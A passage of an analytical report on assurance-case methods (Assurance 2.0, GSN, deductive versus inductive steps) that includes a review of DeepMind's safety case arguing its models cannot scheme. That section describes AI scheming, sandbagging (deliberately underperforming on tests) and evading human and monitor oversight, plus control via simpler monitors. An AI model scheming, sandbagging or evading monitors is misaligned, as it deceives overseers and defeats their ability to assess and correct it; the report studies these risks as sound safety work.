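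Eliminative argumentation has no separate check for missing evidence. If the door team has no report, the doubts that the report should have eliminated remain. The method is more explicit about contrary evidence. If a 300th test fails, the developers can fix the controller, restrict the claim to certain conditions, or show that the failure was a false alarm. They can also accept lower confidence, or leave the argument unchanged if it already includes a doubt that would explain the failure.

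### Carnap's two levels

Another proposal is to borrow the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's two-level language of science. Carnap distinguished observational terms, which describe what people can see or measure directly, from theoretical terms such as "electron". Correspondence rules connect the two levels but only partly define the theoretical terms, so the content of a theory always goes beyond any set of observations.

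For the door controller, "the door opened in test 212" would be an observational statement and "reliability of at least 0.99" a theoretical one. A correspondence rule would connect the test results to the reliability, much as a theory of testing does in the upper block of Assurance 2.0. This makes clear that reliability is more than a count of successful tests, and a reviewer could use the rule to ask which conditions the tests must cover. But the two levels alone would not reveal that the observations came from the wrong build, so the argument would still need something like a provenance side-claim.

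### What each method catches

This table shows where the main methods deal with each question:

| Method | Is the evidence there? | Is it trustworthy? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance 2.0 | Validity check | Lower block and its side-claim | Upper block |
| Rushby's earlier division | Evidential step | Weight of the evidential step | The same weight |
| GSN, version 3 | Audit at the end of the review | Audit, or a confidence argument on the solution | Arrow, criticised in review |
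| Hawkins and colleagues | Citation in the safety argument | Confidence argument: trustworthiness | Confidence argument: appropriateness |
| OMG metamodel | Reference to an artifact | Recorded details of the artifact | AssertedEvidence link |
| Eliminative argumentation | Doubts remain without it | Undermining defeaters | Undercutting defeaters |

Assurance 2.0 is the quickest way to find a missing report, and the only one of these methods with fixed rules for how a missing report affects every claim above it. In a GSN audit, a reviewer has to open the report, and so can find one that is present but wrong.

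With Rushby's single weight, an assessor can catch problems that are tolerable separately but not together. For example, the door tests might be slightly too easy and the oracle slightly unreliable. Reviewers who judge trust and support in different places might accept both flaws, while an assessor who weighs them together might find that the evidence falls below the threshold.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same weakness. If one faulty simulator produced the test results for both the doors and the brakes, the two sets of results would look independent in the safety argument. Someone should notice the connection in the overall confidence argument. The OMG's metamodel is better suited to clerical faults, such as one outdated build among thousands of test records.

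Eliminative argumentation has the best chance of exposing the easy tests, because the reviewer starts by asking how train doors fail and will probably think of a caught bag. A reviewer who starts with the report sees 299 successes. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that changing the process of writing safety cases will improve them more than new notations and tools will. He seems to be right about this fault, since all of these methods can record the bag problem, but only after someone thinks of it.

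## Can the step from what was measured to what it means be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the block leading from "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage" to "there is no unreachable code" should be deductive, meaning that the measured claim and the side-claim together guarantee the useful claim. They also say that assessors should weigh how strongly the measurement supports the useful claim. These demands seem to conflict, because assessors have nothing left to weigh if the subclaims guarantee the useful claim. If they do have to weigh the step, it looks inductive, meaning that its subclaims make the useful claim likely but don't guarantee it. The uncertainty would then only have moved from the evidence block to the block above.

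The authors' own numbers support this objection. If a step is deductive, its conclusion must be at least as probable as its subclaims taken together. Yet in the December 2025 example, full coverage makes the absence of unreachable code only 95 per cent probable. In their May 2024 report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors multiply confidence in a parent claim by a factor that reflects how good the justification is. In their example, DO-178C's level D, one large step inspires less confidence than two small ones, although assessors judge all three deductive. A factor below 1 makes no sense for a step that really is deductive, so it can only express doubt about whether the assessors judged the step correctly.

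The problem arose when Assurance 2.0 split the old evidential step in two. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) conceded that every assurance case is, strictly speaking, inductive, because nobody is omniscient, but he held that his method confined all inductive doubt to the evidential steps. This was possible because a single evidential step led from the test report to the useful claim. In Assurance 2.0, the upper half of that step, from what was measured to what it means, is a reasoning step, which should contain no inductive doubt.

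Rushby rejected a similar arrangement in 2015. A team that has reviewed its requirements but might have missed something can accept "the requirements are correct" directly, on somewhat weak evidence, or it can firmly establish "we reviewed the requirements", which only suggests that they are correct. Rushby acknowledged that these options could seem equivalent, but he accepted only the first, because he had a rigorous way to evaluate deductive reasoning steps and none for inductive ones. "We reviewed the requirements" is a typical measured claim, so Assurance 2.0 meets his 2015 standard only if developers can make a deductive step from the measured claim to what it means.

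### The missing premise

Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer is that developers should find whatever the step lacks. Let S be the measured claim, W the side-claim and C the useful claim. If S and W only suggest C, some missing premise M would complete the step:

(W ∧ M ∧ S) → C

The missing premise, M, may combine several conditions. Rushby argued in 2015 that if nobody can imagine a suitable M, the step is a fallacy. A developer who marks a step "inductive" admits that M exists without identifying it, so reviewers have nothing specific to challenge. While developers look for M, they can attach a defeater or add an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here", which Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 as a constant reminder of the gap.

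The coverage example shows how this search can succeed. Earlier sections introduced two of the conditions. The team must measure coverage on the executable code, and the tests must run the whole program through its normal inputs instead of calling functions directly. The team must also show that the tests ran every instruction, because tests can satisfy the definition of MC/DC without doing so. Suppose a compiler leaves an instruction immediately after an unconditional jump, and nothing else in the program leads to it. That instruction can never run, but MC/DC doesn't require it to, because it contains no decision and is not an entry or exit point.

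If all three conditions hold, the step is deductive. Every instruction ran in tests that used the program's normal inputs, so every instruction is reachable. The earlier calculation gave a program with unreachable code a 5 per cent chance of showing full coverage. Under these conditions that chance is zero, so the 5 per cent must come from doubt about whether the conditions hold. This largely answers the objection for this example. Assessors can weigh the evidence for the conditions and deduce what follows if they are true.

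Other useful claims are harder. Bloomfield and Rushby also use MC/DC coverage to support the claim that the code contains no unintended functions. But a programmer could add an unwanted line to a branch that the requirements do call for. The tests would run that line along with the rest of the branch, and coverage would be full. The table compares four steps:

| Useful claim | What would make the step deductive | Can developers establish it? |
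|---|---|---|
| There is no unreachable code | The tests ran every instruction through the program's normal inputs | Yes, from test records |
| There are no unintended functions | Every unintended function has code of its own that the tests would not run | Seldom |
| Reliability is at least 0.99, after 299 tests without a failure | The successes were not luck | No, but the claim can include the uncertainty |
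| The requirements are correct, after a review | The review found every error | Hardly, since this almost repeats the claim |

For reliability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the uncertainty in the claim, as a probability. For example, "Reliability is at least 0.99, with 95 per cent confidence" follows deductively from statistical theory if the tests were independent and resembled real use.

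An author can make any step deductive by adding the premise "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent claim". An added premise M is therefore useful only if people can check it without already believing the conclusion. In the requirements review, "the review found every error" tells reviewers exactly what they have to believe, but it is as doubtful as the claim it supports.

Rushby also argued that nobody can estimate the doubt in an inductive step. If developers knew anything about M, it would be irresponsible to leave it out, so they must know nothing about it. This is too quick. A company whose past reviews missed one error in twenty can estimate how likely its latest review is to have missed something, without knowing what. By 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby were assigning probabilities to such doubts themselves:

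P(C is false) ≤ P(doubts about deductiveness) + P(doubts about evidence) + P(other doubts about reasoning)

If the three terms are 1, 2 and 1 per cent, the claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being false. The bound holds only if the developers have identified every remaining doubt, so it does not account for an M that nobody has thought of.

### Has the doubt only moved?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon raises the same objection about hazards. Most safety arguments have roughly this form: the team looked for hazards adequately, the system manages every hazard they found, and so it manages every hazard. This is inductive because an accident could reveal a hazard the team missed. Changing the first premise to "the team identified all hazards" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon says this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

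Rushby recommends almost exactly this change and insists that it "is not a trick". Graydon is right that the doubt is as large as before, but it now attaches to a particular sentence. This helps because a reviewer can ask how the team searched for hazards, how carefully, and how well the method has worked in the past. Similarly, moving the doubt about coverage to the upper block helps if a testing specialist examines that block, but achieves little if nobody does.

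Rushby's 2015 report uses the example of the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the change in temperature. The law fails if something rigid encases part of the bar, or if someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that such unstated conditions, called provisos, were a serious problem for understanding scientific theories, though other philosophers disagreed. Provisos also prevent developers from ever being certain that a side-claim in an assurance argument is complete, so one could call every reasoning step inductive.

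Rushby replies that developers can't act on this label because they can't estimate the size of an unknown exception. With a deductive step, they list their conditions and declare that "this is where we make our stand". He concedes that this is hubris philosophically, but expects such a definite statement to prompt better reviews. Experiments could test this prediction about reviewers, but a logician could accept it and still call the step inductive.

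The phrase "as deductive as possible" allows exceptions, which developers can cover with an assumption or accept as a residual risk. But Bloomfield and Rushby require an assumption to have an indefeasible justification, and justifying the assumption that "the review found every error" would be as hard as justifying the original step. To accept the gap as a residual risk, the developers would have to show that the risk is small. Either way, the gap is visible, but calling it an assumption or a residual risk does not make the requirements more likely to be correct.

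### Indefeasible belief

Bloomfield and Rushby apply indefeasibility throughout, a standard from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would overturn it. Plato equated knowledge with justified true belief. Bertrand Russell described someone who believes it is two o'clock because a clock reads two. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so the belief has a justification but is true only by luck. Edmund Gettier published further examples in 1963, and philosophers have since proposed many stricter conditions for knowledge. One is that the justification must be indefeasible.

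A coverage tool that always prints "100 per cent" is like a stopped clock, which is right only by coincidence. If the tests happen to cover everything, the team's belief that they do is true and a report supports it. But the team would lose its reason for the belief if it learned how the tool works, so the justification is defeasible. To meet the standard of indefeasible justification, the team has to look for such problems and deal with them.

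It is less clear how anyone can tell that a justification is indefeasible. Rushby first requires that no new evidence would change the belief, then says that, more realistically, "we cannot imagine any". The second version makes the standard depend on what people can imagine rather than on the facts. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case stops being indefeasible when there "may be doubts that we do not know about". Read literally, this rules out every case, since there may always be such doubts. On the more lenient reading, a team with little imagination passes easily, so one that never thought of the instruction after the jump could sincerely call its coverage step indefeasible.

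In practice, assessors can only judge how hard people looked for problems, which method they used and who took part, as engineers already do for hazard analysis. This is a sensible test, but it measures diligence, and a diligent team can still miss a problem.

Rushby also thinks the standard depends on being able to predict how the system and its surroundings will behave. Aircraft regulators work hard to ensure this. An aircraft may have as many as 30 separately certified control laws, with complex rules for switching between them, because a single adaptive law would be too hard to predict. Rushby expected such predictability to become rarer in newer systems. Where it is missing, he suggests making a weaker claim. For example, a simple monitor can watch a complicated component and switch to a cruder backup when necessary. Developers then need strong assurance of safety only for the monitor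 and the backup.

### The Ace of Hearts

Evidence that supports a claim may not support what follows from that claim, even when every reasoning step is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a playing card. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and reports that it is an ace. This supports the claim that the card is the Ace of Hearts, which entails that it is red. But the report doesn't make it more likely that the card is red, because it could just as easily be the Ace of Clubs.

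| Claim | Probability before | Probability after learning it is an ace |
|---|---|---|
| The card is the Ace of Hearts | 1.9% | 25% |
| The card is red | 50% | 50% |

A report of an ace strongly supports "the card is the Ace of Hearts" by the measures assessors use. The report is 17 times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false, which is close to the ratio of 19 for the strong coverage evidence in the earlier example. For "the card is red", the ratio is 1.

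Unlike support, probability carries over through entailment, so if one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the report had made the Ace of Hearts 95 per cent probable, "red" would have been at least 95 per cent probable too. Assessors risk error when they accept a claim because the evidence for it has a lot of weight, without checking that the claim has become probable, and then treat everything it entails as established.

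The same thing can happen with a coverage report. Suppose the useful claim is "the program has no unreachable code and no unintended functions", and engineers wrote the tests from the code instead of the requirements. The report could strongly support the combined claim by supporting its first half. The combined claim entails that there are no unintended functions, but these tests provide almost no evidence about whether there are any.

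Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same remedy they used for Linda the bank teller, which is to require indefeasible support for every part of a compound claim. "Ace of Hearts" means "an ace and a heart", and there is no evidence for "a heart", so an assessor should reject the claim. Rushby thought this requirement was enough to resolve an earlier version of the example.

The remedy works well when the parts of a claim are obvious, but logic does not determine what those parts are. "The card is the Ace of Hearts" also entails "the card is the Ace of Hearts or is not an ace". Learning that the card is an ace lowers the probability of this second claim from 94 per cent (49 cards out of 52) to 25 per cent. Any evidence that falls short of proof will count against some consequence of the claim it supports. Assessors therefore can't require the evidence to support every consequence, and have to decide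 which parts matter.

Most of the protection comes from the requirement that the step be "indefeasible". If a claim has two parts and each is at least 95 per cent probable, the whole claim is at least 90 per cent probable, and so is everything it entails. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention carrying the probabilities up to the next claim and weighing the evidence again there. This would catch the mistake about colour, but assessors might have to repeat it at each higher level of the argument.

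### Is deduction the right model?

Trudy Govier's criticism of Natural Language Deductivism, as Bloomfield and Rushby present it, is that deductive proof does not adequately represent the informal arguments people use in debate. An example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which Rushby discusses, shows why someone might agree. Scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. This argument is reasonable as it stands, but turning it into a proof that Peterson is not a Catholic requires adding a premise such as "Peterson is typical of Swedes in his religion", which the speaker never stated and might not accept.

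Another philosopher, Leo Groarke, has defended deductivism against Govier. In the version that Bloomfield and Rushby adopt, plausible premises give a plausible conclusion, so "Peterson is typical" could be an acceptable premise.

The complaint about putting words into a speaker's mouth is weaker in assurance, where developers write their own premises and can change them. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say they are not trying to model informal argument in general. But plausible premises do not always give a plausible conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 90 per cent probable, the chance that all ten are true is about 35 per cent. A large assurance argument may need hundreds of premises, so Bloomfield and Rushby have good reason to demand more than plausibility.

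Graydon's doubts are more practical. He points out that people may call an argument "formal" because it follows strict rules about which parts can connect, because it uses symbols instead of sentences, or because it reasons deductively. He searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise assurance arguments and selected 20 papers. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none offered substantial evidence for them. He also worries about readability. Managers, operators and safety engineers all need to read a safety argument, and many of them can't read formal logic. In one proposal, for example, the claim that a "detect and avoid" function is correct became a formula in temporal logic.

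Assurance 2.0 avoids much of this burden because its claims stay in ordinary language. But it has strict rules for connecting blocks and a strong preference for deduction, so Graydon's request for evidence of benefits applies here too. He also notes that proving a program matches a formal specification is different from proving a claim about the real world. An assurance argument has to connect the two somewhere, however rigorous its upper blocks are.

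### Where does evidence begin?

Developers partly choose where an argument steps from what was measured to what it means. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, observe that further argument could replace any item of evidence. They also find that safety engineers seem to use the word "evidence" for processes of finding things out, for the resulting information and for documents. In the coverage example, these would be the test campaign, its results and the report. General models of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop arguing and cite evidence. Disciplines such as law rely on their own practical rules.

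A team could support the claim that its tests achieved full coverage by citing a coverage report or by arguing from the individual test logs. If it cites the report, the validity check marks the claim true because the report is present. If it cites the logs, the check applies to the logs, and someone has to justify the step from them to full coverage. The line between checking that evidence is present and judging its merit therefore depends on how the team constructs the argument, even when the tests are the same.

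This freedom also lets developers avoid awkward inductive steps. A team that would otherwise have to argue from "we reviewed the requirements" to "the requirements are correct" could cite an expert's report that concludes the requirements are correct, and use that conclusion as its measured claim. Every reasoning step left in the argument might then be deductive, because the inductive one is inside the expert's report. This breaks the rule that a measured claim should state only what the evidence is. Under that rule, the claim would have to be "an expert concluded that the requirements are correct", and the team would still have to explain why anyone should believe the expert.

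## What did the method find in a review of a frontier AI safety case?

AI developers often have to argue that a model is unable to do something because it failed to do it in tests. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind, arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals while hiding this from the people who oversee them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, used Assurance 2.0 to examine that argument.

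### The reviewers and their material

Stephen Barrett led the review, which a team of six carried out under Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, helped design the review and write the paper, so this was not an independent test of the method. Some of the team had never worked on a safety case. One round of review took four person-months.

The reviewers worked from documents DeepMind had published: the paper containing the safety case, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Mary Phuong, the paper's lead author, clarified the intended top-level claim before they started. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research. They chose to apply the standard for a deployment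 decision, which makes many of the gaps look worse than they would in a research paper. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, not a failing specific to DeepMind.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. During six weeks of structured review, two of them took separate branches of DeepMind's argument diagram and then criticised each other's work. They recorded each doubt as a defeater attached to the node it challenged, and noted whether DeepMind had already raised it. Where DeepMind had left a term undefined, the team supplied its own definition. It defined "severe harm", for instance, as more than a billion dollars of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The team also wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that DeepMind had not justified an important part of its argument.

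The team's pooled notes from the first reading already included many of the final findings, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more than the others. The team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may have prompted some of those notes. But experienced readers might have found much the same problems without the method, and nobody reviewed the same case that way for comparison.

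### DeepMind's argument

The top-level claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. Simplified, the argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its circumstances that it can put to use.
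- The model lacks these abilities, as its poor results in tests show. Lacking either one is supposed to be enough.

The high threshold for stealth comes from an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those employees to succeed at sabotage.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Broadly, the stealth tests measured whether a model could pursue an aim without a person or a monitoring system noticing. DeepMind compared some of the stealth results with human performance. The situational-awareness tests gave a model tasks on a computer and measured whether it discovered and used facts about its own setup.

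The reviewers organise their findings by stage of review. This report sorts their concerns about evidence into three groups: evidence that DeepMind did not supply, doubts about what the tests measured, and doubts about what the results mean.

### Evidence that DeepMind did not supply

The clearest gap is in the evidence for the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind's diagram describes this evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper setting out the analogy with employees. The whole stealth branch depends on that analogy because it determines how stealthy a dangerous model would have to be.

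The presence check ought to catch this, but a program could pass the diagram because it has an entry where the evidence should be, just as it could pass an empty template. People had to read the paper to discover that the entry had a label but no evidence.

DeepMind also did not say which deployment it had in mind, or whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google. It gave no hazard log. It listed objections to its own case but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk those objections left or explain why that risk was acceptable. It also attached evidence directly to claims, without an evidence incorporation block to explain the connection.

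### Doubts about what the tests measured

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check whether the model notices that a setting in its environment prevents it from finishing a task. They estimated that the eleven amount to about three distinct tests.

Other doubts concern the standards for judging the model's results. DeepMind had few human results to compare with the model's, and those varied a lot. It also described its pass thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". DeepMind itself raised both points, as it did about half of the roughly twenty doubts in the reviewers' list.

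More importantly, by the reviewers' account, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, which is one of eleven components in their model of a deployed AI system. The others include memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the system's work. If the measured claim names only the language model, it is accurate, but the argument must then justify the step from that claim to a conclusion about the deployed system.

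The reviewers list their doubts under the heading "Logical validity". Some of these doubts, such as the shortage of human results, concern the merit of the evidence and would normally belong to soundness. They fit under the heading only because an unresolved defeater also counts against validity. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "validity" whether a document is missing or weak, even though one of the method's creators was on the review team.

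### Doubts about what the results mean

DeepMind cites expert consensus that a misaligned model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers checked the two sources it gives. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but not any particular minimum level. The other source, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness. The evidence is relevant, but it supports a weaker claim than DeepMind's.

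The reviewers also say that lacking one ability is not enough, and recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both. The people and software around a model may give it information it could not have found itself, and a model does not have to hide what it is doing if the people around it approve.

The top-level claim covers severe harm of every kind, so even a perfect argument about scheming would not establish it. The reviewers describe how an employee could cause such harm by accident, for example by giving an AI agent far more access than its task requires. DeepMind's text is mostly limited to harm through scheming, and its abstract says "almost certainly incapable", but the claim includes neither qualification.

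The conclusion also applied for only a short time. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months, a period that ended well before the review appeared. The reviewers point out that a developer would be working during those months to improve planning and awareness of context, because customers want them, but the case relies on models lacking these abilities, among others.

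### From "the model failed" to "the model lacks the ability"

The situational-awareness results show how support drains away between the two steps. The reviewers graded three claims in this branch:

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model fails the tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

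In Assurance 2.0, the lower block would start from the records of Gemini 2.5 Pro's test runs. A cautious measured claim would be "in these runs, with these prompts and tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably pass the eleven tests". Its side-claim would be that the team ran the right version of the model and that the scoring worked. If the records are in order, little in this block is open to doubt.

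It is odd, then, that the reviewers found only moderate support for "the model fails the tests". They seem to have read it as a claim about the model's general behaviour, which goes beyond the recorded runs. With the cautious wording, that generalisation would need its own justification higher up in the argument.

The wording of the measured claim also determines where doubts about sandbagging belong. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse than it can, so it would falsify "this is the best the model can do" but not "the model did not pass in these runs". DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument for ruling it out. If the measured claim covers only these runs, the upper block has to include that argument.

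The upper block derives "the model lacks basic situational awareness", and for this it needs a theory of what failure in such tests implies. The theory would have to establish at least four things:

- The tests cover the whole ability. DeepMind's own account of it has three parts (knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking new ones), but the case does not argue that the tests cover all three.
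- The model was trying.
- It did not fail for some other reason, such as clumsiness with tools or a tendency to give up.
- The deployed system could not gain the ability from memory, retrieved documents or repeated sessions, most of which the tests left out.

The support is weakest at the first and last of these. The reviewers judged that the model would be only slightly more likely to fail the tests if it lacked the ability than if it had the ability in a form the tests did not reach. Repeating the same tests would strengthen the claim about what was measured, but it would not help distinguish between these two explanations.

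They gave no figures, because the probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlap. An example with invented figures shows how much the overlap could matter. Suppose a model without the ability fails any given test 90 per cent of the time and a model with it fails 60 per cent of the time, so that each failure is 1.5 times as likely if the ability is missing. Starting from even odds, eleven independent failures would make it about 99 per cent probable that the model lacks the ability. If the tests overlapped so much that the eleven failures were worth only three independent ones, the probability would be about 77 per cent. An assessor who treated overlapping tests as independent could therefore become nearly certain after seeing a few observations repeated.

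The stealth branch follows a similar pattern. The evidence that the model did worse than humans on the tests is moderate, and the evidence that it lacks top human-level stealth is weak. Two of the five tests provide most of the support. The review is inconsistent about two others. Its appendix on weighing evidence says that their results hardly distinguish a model without stealth from one that differs in some other way, such as persuasiveness. But they appear in one of its counter-cases as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

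### Why the review stopped before calculating confidence

The reviewers did not calculate a probability for DeepMind's top-level claim because the method requires them to establish soundness first, and the argument still had unresolved defeaters.

Barrett and a different group had endorsed this order in February 2025. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls it a key strength of Assurance 2.0, since probabilities are poorly suited to testing an argument's logic. The paper's calculations support this point by showing that each of the seven components in a fragment of a cyber-misuse case would need a confidence of about 99.3 per cent for the whole fragment to reach 95 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby have since changed their formulas, but few judgements about what an AI company or an attacker will do could warrant 99.3 per cent confidence under any formula.

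The paper also recommends an order for dealing with doubts. Developers should start with those that could affect logical soundness, such as a challenge to a reasoning step, then address those that might force them to restructure the argument or make wide changes to the system. They should rank the rest by a score that rises with the probability that a doubt is correct and the confidence gained by refuting it, and falls with the effort of investigating it.

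This is a sensible way to avoid improving the evidence for a claim that the argument may soon drop. But the paper's example shows that a doubt about soundness can easily end up in the scored list. One doubt on that list is that new kinds of cyber attack have gone undetected for weeks, which challenges the claim that monitoring detects them all within a day. The paper scores this doubt, at 1.38 against 0.85 for another, because it concerns evidence and not a reasoning step. But if the doubt is correct, the claim is false, so the doubt affects soundness as much as any flaw in the reasoning.

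### Can a learned system support such a claim?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give a more general reason to expect trouble. Assurance for critical software rests largely on understanding how the software works in every circumstance, and engineers seldom have that understanding of behaviour a system has learned from data. They have to treat the model as a black box and rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (having people try to make it misbehave), which Bloomfield and Rushby think "deliver very low confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby also write that AI evaluation lacks the theories needed to go "from something measured to something useful". The reviewers found this gap between the situational-awareness results and the claim above them.

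Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a stronger claim of inability: a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core is designed to contain too little fissile material. They consider this much stronger than an argument that allows enough material in the core and then calculates that an explosion is very unlikely. DeepMind also claims an inability, but it can only report that the ability did not appear when people looked for it, and can't show that the model's design lacks something the ability requires.

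I think this doubt is well founded, but it makes part of the review less informative. One counter-case is that black-box testing cannot give enough assurance for a system capable of severe harm. That objection would apply to any safety case built on such tests, however good the tests were, so we learn little from it about DeepMind's in particular. The review also found that nine tests measured nearly the same thing and that the promised threat modelling was missing. These findings are more useful because DeepMind could act on them.

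Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on the model and seeking strong assurance for a simpler guard around it, like the monitor that Rushby proposed for complicated components. The developers would then argue that the system keeps the model under control, not that the model is incapable of harm. DeepMind's case is already partly an argument for control, since its threshold for stealth assumes effective human oversight. Some reviewers noted at the outset that they could not tell which kind of argument it was.

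### Recommendations and later use

Most of the review's recommendations are for developers to write down what the reviewers had to guess. A safety case should state the decision it supports, the exact version of the model, the deployment, and the changes that would make the case invalid. For each evaluation, developers should disclose the prompts, tools and thresholds, any measures against sandbagging, and why they think the result carries over to real use. They should also say which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Reviewers should form their own view of the weak points before reading the developer's, and ideally should be able to run tests themselves. The reviewers suggest giving trusted outsiders controlled access to details that must stay secret.

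The paper describes itself as a first response in a possible exchange with the developer, DeepMind. The company does not appear to have replied publicly, so outsiders don't know which objections it would accept.

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues, again including Bloomfield, used DeepMind's case and the review in a further trial. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and used DeepMind's case as a component of the company's own safety case. As they developed the company's case, they withdrew the justification for oversight taken from DeepMind's and worked on a separate argument about overseeing the code. They concluded that companies building on frontier models would benefit from component safety cases, which developers do not currently provide. The trial shows that people can reuse and revise such a case, but not how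 well a real company would manage it, because the researchers played all the roles themselves.

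## Does the separation help the people who build and review cases?

The practical argument for the separation is that people have limited attention. If a program checks that an argument is complete, they can spend more of that attention judging whether the argument is any good. This works only if they make that judgement and do not treat the completed check as a substitute for it.

### Finding gaps during construction

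Bloomfield and colleagues recommend running the validity check often while a case is under construction. Most claims are unsupported at first, and more gain support as evidence arrives. The results help a team estimate its progress and decide where to work next. This is probably the most certain of the claimed benefits, because finding an empty branch takes no judgement, and a person who traces hundreds of branches by hand will eventually miss one.

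When a reviewer doubts one step of the argument, the check updates the claims above that step but not those below it. Suppose a block near the top defines "the train is safe" as a limit on the rate of derailments, and a reviewer objects that this leaves out the doors. The check then marks the top claim as unsupported, but everything below the definition stays marked as true, even though some of it may now support the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that no calculation can decide which parts of a case need revision. The marks can therefore only guide people to the parts they should examine.

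Evidence also remains present after the system changes. When developers release a new build, the coverage report for the old one is still on file, so the measured claim remains true under the published rule until somebody withdraws the report or attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby want each package of evidence to record the software version, which would let a program compare it with the version in service, but the presence rule doesn't require that comparison. Without it, the check is most likely to mislead just after a change, when a team most needs to know which evidence still applies.

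### Checks that go beyond presence

Programs can check more than presence. Murugesan and colleagues, whose rules for adequate evidence came up earlier, describe each statement in a case by its object, its property and its environment. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" has the software as its object and "fit for purpose" as its property. Once every statement has these labels, a logic program can look for several kinds of fault:

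| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The same system must not have both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Completeness | Every assessment must have the label "process complete" |
| Correct use of a theory | The case must supply every property and item of evidence that the theory requires |
| Compatible theories | The case must not combine requirements testing for DO-178C's level C with code coverage for level A |

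In the ArduCopter case, the completeness rule showed that the security assessment was missing its label. Such checks are useful in a large case, where two contradictory statements may be far apart and have different authors.

Like the adequacy rules, these checks depend on the labels. Murugesan and colleagues return to the example of Tim, the young driver, and imagine a testimonial that praises his driving but mentions a minor accident missing from the official records. The accident contradicts the claim that he has had none, but the program can report this only if the accident appears in the labels. In 2024 the team said the language models that suggest labels gave only limited support. Bloomfield and Rushby were also exploring using language models to reword claims, because they had found that many arguments use terms inconsistently.

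A language model could also read the testimonial or test report itself, and might detect an accident or a wrong build number that nobody had labelled. The model would then be assessing the merit of the evidence, so a team would need to know how often it misses problems before using it in place of a human reader.

Murugesan and colleagues tried their checks on avionics and nuclear cases and report positive feedback from authors and evaluators. They give no figures for faults found, false alarms or time saved. Their work also weakens one reason for separating validity from soundness where Assurance 2.0 does. Consistency depends on what claims mean, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a matter of soundness, but a program can check some aspects of consistency.

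### Smaller arguments and shared theories

Bloomfield and Rushby keep arguments small by leaving test results and theories outside the tree. This is sensible, but it does not depend on separating validity from soundness, since any method that lets an argument cite a document can leave the details in that document. The two-block format makes the tree larger. Each item of evidence needs an extra claim and an extra argument node, so a case with 100 items gains 200 nodes, before counting any side-claims.

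Shared theories could save more work. Bloomfield and Rushby regard a generally accepted theory as "pre-certified". Their software can generate parts of an argument from a library of theories. It can also list the theories a case uses, so evaluators can quickly see what the case relies on. A shared theory for a method as common as MC/DC testing could spare many projects from repeating the same justification. But a mistake in a popular theory would affect every case that cites it.

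The saving also depends on people reusing each other's work. Safety engineers have had something similar since the 1990s in argument patterns, which are reusable structures for common problems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, write that there are very few reports of their reuse, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences. Reuse may therefore be more common than the literature suggests, but there is little evidence that it has saved much work.

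### The Nimrod safety case

Moving detail out of the argument is dangerous if nobody reads that detail. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished about eighteen months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

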